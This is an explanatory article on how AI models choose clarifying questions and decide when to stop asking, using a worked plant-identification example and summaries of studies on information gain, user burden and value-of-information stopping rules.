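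MedClarify asked an average of 8.96 questions per case, and the unscored version asked 9.81. The limit was ten, so most interviews must have run to nearly full length. The advantage also varied with the model. On one collection of 129 cases, MedClarify improved DeepSeek-R1 by 7.8 points but GPT-5.1 by only 2.3, which is about three patients.

### Looking further ahead

The loop as described looks only one question ahead. It picks the question that would leave the assistant best informed if the conversation ended after its answer, so it can choose poorly when two answers are useful only together.

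In an invented example, a boiler keeps cutting out, and the fan and the pump are equally likely to be the cause. On the older model, two flashes of the warning light mean the fan and three mean the pump. On the newer model, the codes are reversed. The owner is equally likely to have either model, and each fault is as common on one model as on the other. Asking which model it is reveals nothing about the fault, so the gain is 0. Counting the flashes also gains 0, because without knowing the model, either count is equally likely to mean the fan or the pump. Together, the two answers identify the fault with certainty, a gain of 1 bit. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would prefer any question with a gain of 0.01 bits to either of these, and might conclude that nothing was worth asking.

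*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) calls the one-step approach *myopic* and describes a related case, in which a feature gives no information about the class but shows which other feature to ask for next. For the gardener, such a question could be "Is it in flower, or has it gone to seed?" If all three plants are equally likely to be at either stage, the answer does not favour any of them, but the assistant can use it to decide whether to ask about the flowers or the fruit.

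A planner that looks ahead scores a question by what the assistant could do after each possible answer, including asking the best follow-up question. It scores follow-ups the same way until it reaches its depth limit. With five candidate questions at each turn and two possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means simulating 10 answers. Looking a second question ahead adds 100, and a third adds 1,000. Each simulated answer may require a call to a language model.

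Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the problem. Aronsson and Chehreghani note that one-step choice can be optimal when no feature has this kind of delayed value, but can perform arbitrarily badly when some do. Their method learns which features to request, and in what order, from records in which every feature is filled in. Across 12 datasets, it beat one-step methods where features had delayed value and stayed competitive elsewhere. But it needs those complete records for training, and an assistant that answers questions about any plant, rash or boiler will rarely have them.

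Medical guidelines contain many such questions. Huang and colleagues turned diagnostic pathways from guidelines and textbooks into tasks where an early finding decides which question matters next. With pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the pathway's order reached the right recommendation more often, even among conversations that had collected every necessary fact. But the models chose the order themselves, so misunderstanding the case may have caused both the muddled order and the wrong answer.

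### Recognising the fact that matters

An assistant can use information gain to rank questions once it has probabilities for them. A model on its own has to work out which of many unknown facts bears on the answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolated this skill with problems that lack at most one fact. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?", which nobody can answer without knowing how many she started with. The model chooses from a list of questions, only some of which would let it solve the problem if answered.

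The benchmark has four sets of problems: school mathematics word problems, the same kind of problems written as equations, logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, and block-stacking plans. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose a right question in over 90% of the mathematics problems, but in at most 50% of the logic puzzles and 47% of the block problems. A simple computer search that worked backward from the goal for up to ten steps solved 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the block problems.

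A model that can solve a complete puzzle may still fail to ask for the fact missing from an incomplete one. Li and colleagues restored missing facts to the 1,150 logic puzzles and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, could solve at least one completed version of every puzzle, though it had picked a right question for only 37.4% of them. A model can solve a complete puzzle by following the rules forward from the facts, but to find the missing fact it has to consider what would follow if each unknown were true and if it were false, which is the same work as imagining answers in the loop.

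In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested newer models on similar logic puzzles with up to three missing facts. When told that exactly one fact was missing, GPT-5 identified it in 58.5% of puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash in 78.0%. With three missing, GPT-5 identified the right set in 16.5%, even though it had been told how many to choose. GPT-5 also got worse at judging how many facts it needed as more were missing. It got the number right in 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models tested underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

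### One question at a time, or several at once

An assistant that sends a list of questions has to choose them all before hearing any answers. If the list contains A and B, the gardener has to look at the stem even after finding the bracts that make question B almost useless. If the assistant asks one question at a time, it can choose the second to address whatever the first answer left unsettled.

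Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving models the same total number of questions to ask, either all at once or over several turns. They mainly measured whether the model had collected enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it then gave. Models usually did better when they spread the questions over more turns, both in the logic puzzles and in problems about how networks of genes settle into a stable state. The comparison doesn't account for the effort of answering the questions, which may be greater when they arrive one by one.

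Mathematics was an exception. When the rules allowed only one question per turn, models often stopped early and guessed. In equation problems with four missing quantities, gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, took 2.4 turns on average and got enough facts in 60% of cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 99.8% of the same problems. A model that underestimates how much is missing may do better if it has to list everything it needs at the start, because each extra turn is another chance to stop.

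Asking questions one at a time also gives a model a chance to recover from a poor first question. In the logic puzzles with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared conversations whose first question was useful with those in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with sufficient facts differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. Every conversation in the second group included a useful question, so the result is weak evidence about models that keep asking unhelpful ones.

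Models that were good at finding the missing facts in one kind of problem were not reliably good at it in another. In logic puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 collected enough facts in 95.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38.0%. In gene networks with four missing facts, where the task was to predict the final state, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 90.6% to GPT-5's 62.8%. A developer would therefore have to test a model on plants to learn whether it asks good questions about them.

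### Right answers without the facts

A model's final accuracy can make its questions look better than they were. In the logic puzzles with three missing facts, Gemini 3 Flash collected enough information in 40.5% of cases but gave the right answer in 67.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, collected enough in 27.5% and was right in 61.8%. Each model therefore answered correctly without enough information in at least a quarter of all cases.

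This happens because each puzzle has only two possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time. If the two models were right whenever they had enough facts, they were right in a little under half of the remaining cases, about as often as guessing would be. In one of the gene tasks, with four starting values missing, Qwen3.5-35B never obtained the facts that determine whether a certain gene ends up on or off, and it was still right 48.5% of the time.

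Huang and colleagues set each problem several times, with the same opening information but a different hidden answer, so that a model could not do well by guessing. Real cases lack this safeguard. In the multiple-choice medical cases described earlier, a model was often right before asking anything. A gardener's assistant that always said "cow parsley" would be right six times in ten, so a test of its questions needs to record what the assistant found out as well as whether it named the right plant.

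A model can ask good questions and still give the wrong answer, because it also has to use the replies. In games of twenty questions about 111 animals, places, foods and common objects, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked equally informative questions on average, with each question expected to remove about 20% of the remaining uncertainty. GPT-5 identified the target in 54% of games and GPT-5-mini in 42%. Luck could explain part of that 13-game gap, but when the researchers gave several models the same finished conversations and asked for the answer, the stronger models again named it more often.

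Huang and colleagues tested whether information gain agrees with human judgement by showing one annotator 200 pairs of questions from these games, without the scores. In 76.5% of pairs, the annotator chose the question with the higher gain as the better one for narrowing the possibilities.

The models were best at broad distinctions. Uncertainty fell quickly over the first few questions, as they established whether the target was an animal or a place, and then levelled off once a few similar candidates remained. Identification often starts at this harder stage. The gardener already knows that she has a tall plant with white, umbrella-shaped flowers, so the remaining task is to tell close relatives apart.

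### What the formula leaves out

The usual calculation of information gain uses the likelihood of each answer and assumes that the person can give one. MedClarify's simulated patient had the whole medical record, so it could answer when the system asked for the result of a cold agglutinin test, which looks for certain antibodies in the blood. Somebody describing a rash from home could not answer that question. This access matters because the model's accuracy suffered most without laboratory and imaging results. In one of the three collections, when only the imaging results were hidden, MedClarify's questions raised accuracy by 23.7 points over asking nothing. Much of that improvement would be unavailable to a patient who has not had a scan.

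The formula can allow for this if "I can't tell" counts as a possible answer. Suppose that 60% of gardeners can't tell whether their plant has bracts, whichever species it is. Question A then provides no information in 60% of cases, and its gain drops from 0.55 bits to 0.22. If everyone can see the stem, question B becomes the better choice, with a gain of 0.27 bits. The 60% figure is hard to find, because field guides list the features that separate species but seldom report how many beginners can find them.

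The calculation does not include safety. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, though they acknowledge that getting an answer can involve delay, an invasive procedure or risk. Wong and colleagues did not assess whether MedClarify's questions were safe or clinically appropriate. Crushed hemlock leaves are often said to smell like mice, so asking the gardener to crush and sniff a leaf might separate her candidates well, but she would be handling a plant that could be poisonous. An assistant should discard questions like that before it compares gains, and ask instead about something she can see without touching the plant.

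## What a question costs the person who answers it

The gardener can read "Does the stem have purple blotches?" in a few seconds, but to answer it she has to walk round the shed, find the plant, bend down to look, come back and type. She may then have to wait for the next message. Being held up is irritating, and she may give up. Some questions also ask for facts that people would rather keep private.

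Researchers have measured some of these parts much better than others. They have timed people reading and answering questions, counted how many questions people answer before they stop, and used questionnaires to measure satisfaction and trust. They have the least evidence about going to look for an answer, because participants in experiments usually have it on the screen or fresh in their memory.

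### Reading, typing and waiting

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) timed 101 people answering questions about products. Each participant read an Amazon product description, which then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system used the correct answers for 53 participants, whatever they answered, and the participants' own answers for the other 48.

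The median answer took about 5 seconds in the first group and 4 in the second. In the first group, correct answers took a median of 4.7 seconds and "not sure" answers took 8.2. Questions that people can't answer therefore take them longer and give the assistant less information.

Typed answers take longer, but an assistant may need fewer of them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) had 76 people describe photographs so that an image generator could reproduce them. An assistant asked up to 15 questions about each photograph, and people could stop at any point. The assistant was an ordinary open model in half the rounds and a version with extra training in asking useful questions in the other half. With the trained version, questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer. But people answered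 an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the photograph. Neither question counts nor word counts alone would have shown both the longer exchanges and the time saved, and neither measures mental effort, as the researchers acknowledge.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat, with people who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. The doctors who watched the chats said older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list. Halfway through the study, AMIE's replies became so slow that the researchers switched to a faster model.

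A question can also save effort. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people using chatbots for health information, reports that participants tried to judge whether they had described their symptoms well enough. Some remembered what doctors usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how severe it was, and used that as a checklist. A specific question from the assistant would spare them some of this work.

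### How many questions people will answer

In two other studies, crowd workers answered questions to find a product. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) had 21 participants, and *Learning to Ask* (2024) had 26.

| Study | Average questions answered per product | Wrong answers | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, mistakes ignored | 11.4 | 17% | 10% |
| Zou and colleagues, people's own answers used | 21 | 12% | 10% |
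| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 15 | about 1.5% | 3.5% |
| *Learning to Ask* | 9 | 12% | 11% |

These averages probably overstate most people's patience, because the participants were paid and the questions took only seconds. In *Learning to Ask*, people answered nine questions on average but said afterwards they would be willing to answer six.

People are more patient when the questions seem to be helping. When Zou and colleagues' system ignored mistakes, 77% of participants said they stopped because they had found the product, 14% because they were tired and 7% because the questions were irrelevant. When it used people's own answers, those figures were 38%, 34% and 22%. The researchers think the mistakes made the system take longer to find the product. Fewer people also found the system helpful when it used their own answers (66%, compared with 84%).

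People who stop answering questions early may be satisfied rather than annoyed. In the image study, people answered fewer questions from the better assistant, and Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that they stopped once they felt they had said enough. A developer who sees only that people left after three questions can't tell whether they were satisfied or annoyed.

Patients may tolerate more questions than shoppers. Of the 114 people who began a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it, and the other 14 did not because of technical faults, departures from the protocol or the study's exclusion rules. No patient asked to end the conversation. But they were being paid, a doctor was watching, and the questions were about their own health.

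### Satisfaction and trust

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, had 24 people put requests to chatbots that asked zero, three, five or seven questions before answering. For open-ended requests, such as whether a good situation can come out of any bad one, average satisfaction out of 5 was 3.64 with no questions, 3.44 with three, 3.57 with five and 4.33 with seven. For requests such as where to watch a television series, it was 4.36 with no questions and between 4.13 and 4.20 when the chatbot asked any. Only the difference between zero and seven questions on open-ended requests was statistically significant, and each average for a chatbot that asked questions came from 9 to 15 conversations. In pilot sessions, ten or more questions tired people out.

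Someone who asks the assistant to identify a plant wants a fact, as in the second kind of request, but the assistant may be unable to supply it without asking a question.

In web search, people can ignore a question they don't want to answer. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined a search engine that displayed clarifying questions with clickable answers. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people clicked an answer than for the search engine overall. The people who chose to click may have differed from other searchers, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

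In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. Some of its answers broke a requirement the person had stated. People felt better understood and more satisfied when the assistant asked questions, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it was closely related to what the assistant had asked about.

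*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines a useful clarifying question as one that leads to higher satisfaction. By that definition, a question about the stem would be useful even if its main effect was to make the gardener trust a wrong identification. Researchers also need to measure whether identifications are accurate and whether users check them.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. After talking to AMIE, fewer than half the patients agreed that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Under 10% gave an unfavourable rating on either point, so many were undecided, and most would have been happy to use it again. The survey measured trust in the whole system, but questions differ greatly in how much the answers reveal. Somebody with a rash who answers a question about recent sexual partners reveals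 far more about themselves than a gardener who describes a plant's stem.

### When people ask before acting

People face the same choice when they help each other. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain and when the alternatives to asking have greater drawbacks.

In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two kinds of drink, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The bartender could list everything, list only one kind or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the uncertainty by saying either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted one of them. They varied the effort of a full answer by giving the bar four drinks or eight.

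With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. But with only four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, because they could list all the drinks.

The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In their model, the right short list is worth 1, the wrong short list is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus a cost for its length. They estimated the numbers from people's choices. The chance that the better short list would be wrong was 0.49 when customers' wishes were uncertain and 0.17 when they were predictable. The cost of the full list was 0.32 with eight drinks and 0.11 with four. The bartender can choose whichever option is better, so the expected regret is the smaller of the two numbers:

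| | Wishes uncertain | Wishes predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Four drinks | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask or to act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. In some scenes the possible mistake was minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, having two options instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third option raised it no further. The risk of a serious mistake, rather than a minor one, raised it by only four or five points.

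Both experiments collected choices and ratings about imagined scenes, and neither varied the burden of asking. Most of the scenes were about what somebody wanted, which is easier to learn by asking than a missing fact about a plant.

### What people leave out and get wrong

An assistant that asks nothing has to rely on what people think to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or websites they trusted.

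When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. They were no better than that group at deciding what to do.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with a gallstone scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to judge which symptoms mattered, as patients do.

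Two people were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the second person how the headache began would have revealed the missing fact, but the models were also inconsistent, so the omission may not fully explain the different advice.

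Better questions would solve only part of this problem. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Simulated users did not reproduce these failures. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its score on a scenario did not predict how well people did on that scenario. Results from simulated patients, such as MedClarify's, may therefore overstate what real people would report.

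People leave out details even when they can see them. In the image study, participants could look at the photograph throughout, but they still added details missing from their descriptions when the assistant asked questions.

People also give wrong answers, at rates between about 1.5% and 17% in the shopping studies. Zou and colleagues found that people almost always answered a small set of questions wrongly, possibly because the wording was ambiguous. The error rate stayed about the same throughout the conversations, so tiredness was probably not the main cause. Developers could avoid many errors by testing their questions on people first and rewriting or dropping the ones that most people get wrong.

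### Making questions easier to answer

Multiple-choice questions save typing and show the person what kind of answer would help. The options should include "none of these" and "I can't tell" so that people don't have to guess. People should also be able to choose more than one option. In the web search study, people clicked several answers in 7.3% of their interactions with the clarifying questions.

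Giving one detailed answer can sometimes take less effort than giving several short ones. In the image study, the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and got more detailed answers. The gardener's assistant could ask "What does the stem look like?" and learn about hairs, ridges and blotches from one answer. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier system that could ask free-text, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and adapted as the user answered or rejected them.

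If the assistant asks one question at a time, the gardener may have to walk behind the shed twice. If the walk is most of the effort, the assistant should ask her to check the stem and the bracts on the same trip. The second answer then takes her only a few extra seconds, which may be worthwhile even if the first answer makes the second less informative.

The gardener could instead send clear pictures of the stem and the flower head. Then she wouldn't need to know what a bract is or decide whether a reddish tinge counts as a blotch. The assistant may also notice a feature it hadn't thought to ask about. But if a picture is blurred, she has to go back and take another, and photographs can reveal more than the question requires, especially when they show a person's body or home.

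Explaining why a question matters may encourage people to answer when they would otherwise stop because it seems irrelevant, though the studies described here did not test this. The explanation should not suggest the answer. If the assistant says that purple blotches mean hemlock, a worried gardener may start to see blotches. The assistant could instead say, "The stem can help tell a poisonous plant from two harmless ones," which gives her the reason without mentioning blotches.

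The assistant can also give a provisional answer with its question, so that people who don't reply still get something useful. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search through conversation, points out that web search users can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results. The provisional answer has to be safe to act on. "Probably cow parsley" names the most likely plant, but a gardener who reads no further may handle hemlock. "It could be poisonous, so don't touch it until you've checked the stem" protects her even if she never replies.

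### Putting a number on the cost

The case for asking few questions is that they take time and patience and may not improve the answer. In the clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues examined how AMIE's list of possible diagnoses changed during each conversation. When AMIE's final first choice was right, the list had improved during the conversation. When it was wrong, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start, although AMIE's stated confidence had risen. Some of that difference comes from sorting the conversations by how they ended, but the result still shows that a long interview can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

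An assistant should be more willing to ask questions when a mistake could be grave, because a question takes the same time to answer whether the mistake it might prevent is trivial or fatal. Finding out whether a headache began suddenly takes a few seconds, and the answer may decide whether somebody goes to hospital. Even when the stakes are high, an assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change what the person does. Asking more also makes it more important to check the final answer, since people who have answered questions tend to check less.

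To weigh a question against a possible mistake, a designer needs a price for it. A simple estimate is:

Question cost = time taken × value of time + chance of giving up × extra loss from giving up + allowance for irritation and lost privacy

The first step is to convert time into the units used for mistakes. In the gardener's example, calling a harmless plant hazardous has a loss of 5. If that mistake wastes half an hour, because she digs up the plant and bags it for nothing, one unit equals six minutes. A three-minute trip to look at the stem then has a loss of 0.5, while a question she can answer in five seconds without getting up has a loss of about 0.01. Time can also be converted into money. Pranav M R and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and at that rate the three-minute trip would cost 60 cents.

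The designer can also use the conversion to check whether the losses are reasonable. Calling hemlock harmless has a loss of 100, which makes it as bad as wasting ten hours. That loss would be far too low if the mistake always poisoned somebody. If it poisoned somebody once in a thousand times, a poisoning would count as 10,000 wasted hours, and the designer can decide whether that is enough.

The person may also give up. Suppose that one gardener in 20 leaves instead of going to look, and that those who leave assume the plant is harmless. With a 0.10 chance of hemlock, their expected loss is 10, compared with 4.5 if the assistant had told them to treat the plant as hazardous. The extra 5.5 adds about 0.3 to the average loss from asking, bringing it to 0.8. If the question comes with a provisional warning and people follow it, the average falls back to 0.5.

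There is no obvious way to weigh irritation and privacy against accuracy. A designer could let people choose between a quick assistant and a more accurate one that asks more questions, then work out how much accuracy they will give up to avoid a question. Tsvilodub and colleagues' model includes a number that they say could be interpreted as the cost of asking. From people's choices, they estimated it at 0.18, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.30, on a scale where the right short list is worth 1. But this is the cost to the bartender who asks, and the customer who has to answer may put it higher or lower.

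## Deciding when to stop asking

The assistant eventually has to stop asking questions and tell the gardener what to do about her plant. It may call hemlock harmless if it stops too soon, but asking for too long sends her behind the shed to check details that won't change its advice. Designers have mostly used four kinds of stopping rule.

| Rule | The assistant stops when | What the designer has to supply |
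|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | It has asked a set number of questions | The number |
| Confidence threshold | Its leading answer reaches a set probability | The threshold |
| Learned controller | A trained model picks "stop" over every remaining question | Many complete cases to train on, and a penalty for each question |
| Value of information minus question cost | No question should improve the decision by more than it costs | A loss for each kind of mistake, and a cost for each question |

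Asking a fixed number of questions is easy to implement, and the assistant can tell people at the start how long the questions will take. But some cases need more questions than others, as with Huang and colleagues' shark and turtle.

A confidence threshold adapts to the case, but a single threshold doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. From the description alone, the assistant is 90% sure that the gardener's plant is harmless. With a 90% threshold, it would tell her so without asking any questions. If calling a hazardous plant harmless has a loss of 100, the expected loss of that answer is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If treating a harmless plant as hazardous has a loss of 5, telling her to treat it as hazardous has an expected loss of only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

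A threshold for the species can fail in the opposite way. Suppose she has found no blotches on the stem but has found feathery bracts. The probability of wild carrot is then 89.8%, so an assistant with a 90% threshold would ask another question. But the probability of hemlock is below 0.2%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about which of two harmless plants she has.

### What an answer is worth

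Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a Harvard Business School book, provided the basis for a rule that does take the losses into account. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* is the other usual source. The rule compares the best decision the assistant could make now with the best decisions it could make after hearing an answer:

Value(question) = Loss(now) − Σ P(answer) × Loss(after that answer)

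Net value(question) = Value(question) − question cost

Here "Loss" means the expected loss of the best advice under a given belief. At each turn, the assistant asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a net value above zero, it stops asking and gives the advice with the smallest expected loss. The assistant can also treat deferring to a botanist as an option with its own expected loss.

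The first line looks like the formula for information gain with loss in place of entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it equals information gain when the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true class and asking questions carries no penalty.

If waiting for an answer has no downside and the answer might change the decision, waiting is always better than deciding now. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* call this a basic theorem of expected utility theory. The assistant can ignore an answer that doesn't help, so hearing one can't make its decisions worse on average, provided its probabilities are right. If no possible answer would change the decision, the question has zero value, however much it reveals about the plant.

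### The gardener's two questions

The table gives the expected loss of each kind of advice after each possible answer. Question A is about the feathery bracts and question B about the purple blotches.

| What the assistant knows | Probability of hemlock | Loss from "treat as hazardous" | Loss from "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her description only | 0.100 | 4.50 | 10.00 |
| "Yes" to A | 0.016 | 4.92 | 1.64 |
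| "No" to A | 0.137 | 4.32 | 13.67 |
| "Yes" to B | 0.667 | 1.67 | 66.67 |
| "No" to B | 0.012 | 4.94 | 1.16 |

If the assistant has to act now, it should say "treat as hazardous", at an expected loss of 4.5. If it asks question B first, it will keep that advice after a "yes" and switch to "harmless" after a "no". A "yes" has probability 0.135 and leaves an expected loss of 1.67, while a "no" has probability 0.865 and leaves an expected loss of 1.16. Asking therefore lowers the expected loss to 0.135 × 1.67 + 0.865 × 1.16 = 1.225, so the value of question B is 4.5 − 1.225 = 3.275.

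Question A would also change the advice, but only if the answer is "yes". A "no" is more likely, and the assistant would then recommend the same precautions as before. The expected loss after question A is 0.305 × 1.64 + 0.695 × 4.32 = 3.5, so the question's value is only 1.0.

So question B is worth more than three times as much as question A, although A provides about twice as much information (0.55 bits against 0.27). Most of A's information distinguishes cow parsley from wild carrot, and confusing the two has a loss of zero in this example.

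The question is useful only because the answer could change the advice. If the assistant would still say "treat as hazardous" whatever she reported about the stem, her trip to check it would leave the expected loss at 4.5.

The last section put the loss from the trip at 0.8, including the risk that she gives up. Subtracting that leaves a net value of about 2.5 for question B (the stem) and 0.2 for question A (the bracts), so the assistant should ask B. One unit of loss is six minutes of her time, so an answer to B is worth up to 20 minutes and an answer to A is worth six. No question could be worth more than 4.5 units, or 27 minutes, because that is all the assistant would save by learning the species for certain.

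Once she has answered question B, the assistant should stop asking questions. If she reported blotches, finding bracts as well would lower the probability of hemlock only to 0.23, and she should still treat the plant as hazardous. If she reported no blotches, the absence of bracts would raise the probability only to 0.016, and "harmless" would still be the better advice. Question A can no longer change the advice, so its value is zero and doesn't justify the five seconds it takes to read.

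If p is the probability of hemlock, "harmless" has the lower expected loss only when 100 × p is less than 5 × (1 − p), which requires p to be below 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%. The assistant therefore needs to be more than 95% sure that a plant is harmless before saying so. A designer could build this into a threshold rule with a separate threshold for each kind of advice. But the thresholds would only determine which advice is best on the current evidence, and the assistant would still need the rest of the calculation to decide whether another question was worth asking.

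How long the assistant should keep asking depends on what the gardener wants the answer for. She may want to know the plant's name as well as whether it can hurt her. Suppose that giving her the name of the wrong harmless plant has a loss of 1. After a "no" about the stem, question A is worth about 0.26. That doesn't justify a second trip, which has a loss of 0.5, but it easily justifies a glance at the flowers while she is still there.

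### Giving the calculation to a language model

Dong and colleagues get the numbers from a language model. The loop is the same as for information gain, except that the assistant compares questions by their net value and stops when no question's benefit outweighs the burden of asking it. The model proposes only multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and it can ask only a limited number of them.

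They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In one, the model had to guess which of 100 animals a player had in mind, for a reward of 1. In another, it had to identify which of 15 diseases a patient had, in cases taken from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. The third task was to predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, based on the traveller's choices in five earlier rounds. The fourth was to shop online for somebody whose request left out details such as size and colour.

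The researchers compared value of information with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to decide for itself when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed numbers and thresholds and kept the best. By their count, value of information matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

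In some of those matches, value of information scored slightly lower than the alternative. The paper scored the animal and disease tasks together, and the scores correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the maximum was 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, value of information scored 14.14, while asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored 14.40. In the shopping task, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, asking nothing scored 0.54 and value of information scored 0.52.

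The advantage was clearer in how the method divided questions between the two tasks. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ask until it was ready, it asked an average of 17.8 questions about an animal and only 6.3 about a patient, although the diagnosis was worth ten times as much. With value of information, it asked 11.8 and 8.1, and correctly identified 76% of the animals instead of 68% and 78% of the diseases instead of 53%.

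Two of their conversations show how this happens. In an animal game, the model had the right answer, alpaca, after eight questions, at 55% confidence. The best remaining question was worth 0.05 points, the same as the penalty for asking it, so the assistant stopped. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In a medical case, the model reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but in the wrong disease, irritable bowel syndrome. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, so eliminating the remaining 10% chance of error was worth up to one point, or 20 times the penalty for a question. The assistant continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. Because the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, the cases don't show how often extra questions correct a diagnosis.

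In a further test with Gemini on the animals and diseases, the best setting for the other rules changed with the penalty for asking a question.

| Price of a question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
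| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it doesn't need retuning when the penalty for asking a question changes. The designer still has to choose the rewards and the penalty, but these choices are judgements about the user's interests and are easier to defend than a threshold of 70%.

When the penalty per question was highest, however, the value-of-information method did worse than asking nothing. If the model's estimates had been right, this could have happened only by bad luck, because the method can always choose to stop immediately. More likely, the model overestimated how much its questions would help, which matters little unless the penalty is large.

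### Fewer questions about what people want

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, applies the same principle to free-text requests. They tested it mainly on questions about what someone wants, so the results may not carry over to questions that a gardener has to go and look to answer.

In one task, an assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A model with extra training in asking questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

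The examples gave REVOIR an advantage by showing it what other users' preferences looked like. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, about as many as the assistant that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so REVOIR must have stopped mainly because it predicted that more questions would not improve the plan.

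The other task, answering questions with several meanings, let the researchers compare value of information with two rules that use the same list of possible meanings but aim only to reduce uncertainty. One picks the question with the largest information gain, minus a penalty for long messages, and the other stops when entropy falls below a threshold. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, REVOIR's best average was 0.55, after 5.6 questions. The information-gain rule never scored above 0.54, even with nine questions, and entropy thresholding scored 0.52 with about four. Reducing uncertainty about what the user meant did not always improve the answer.

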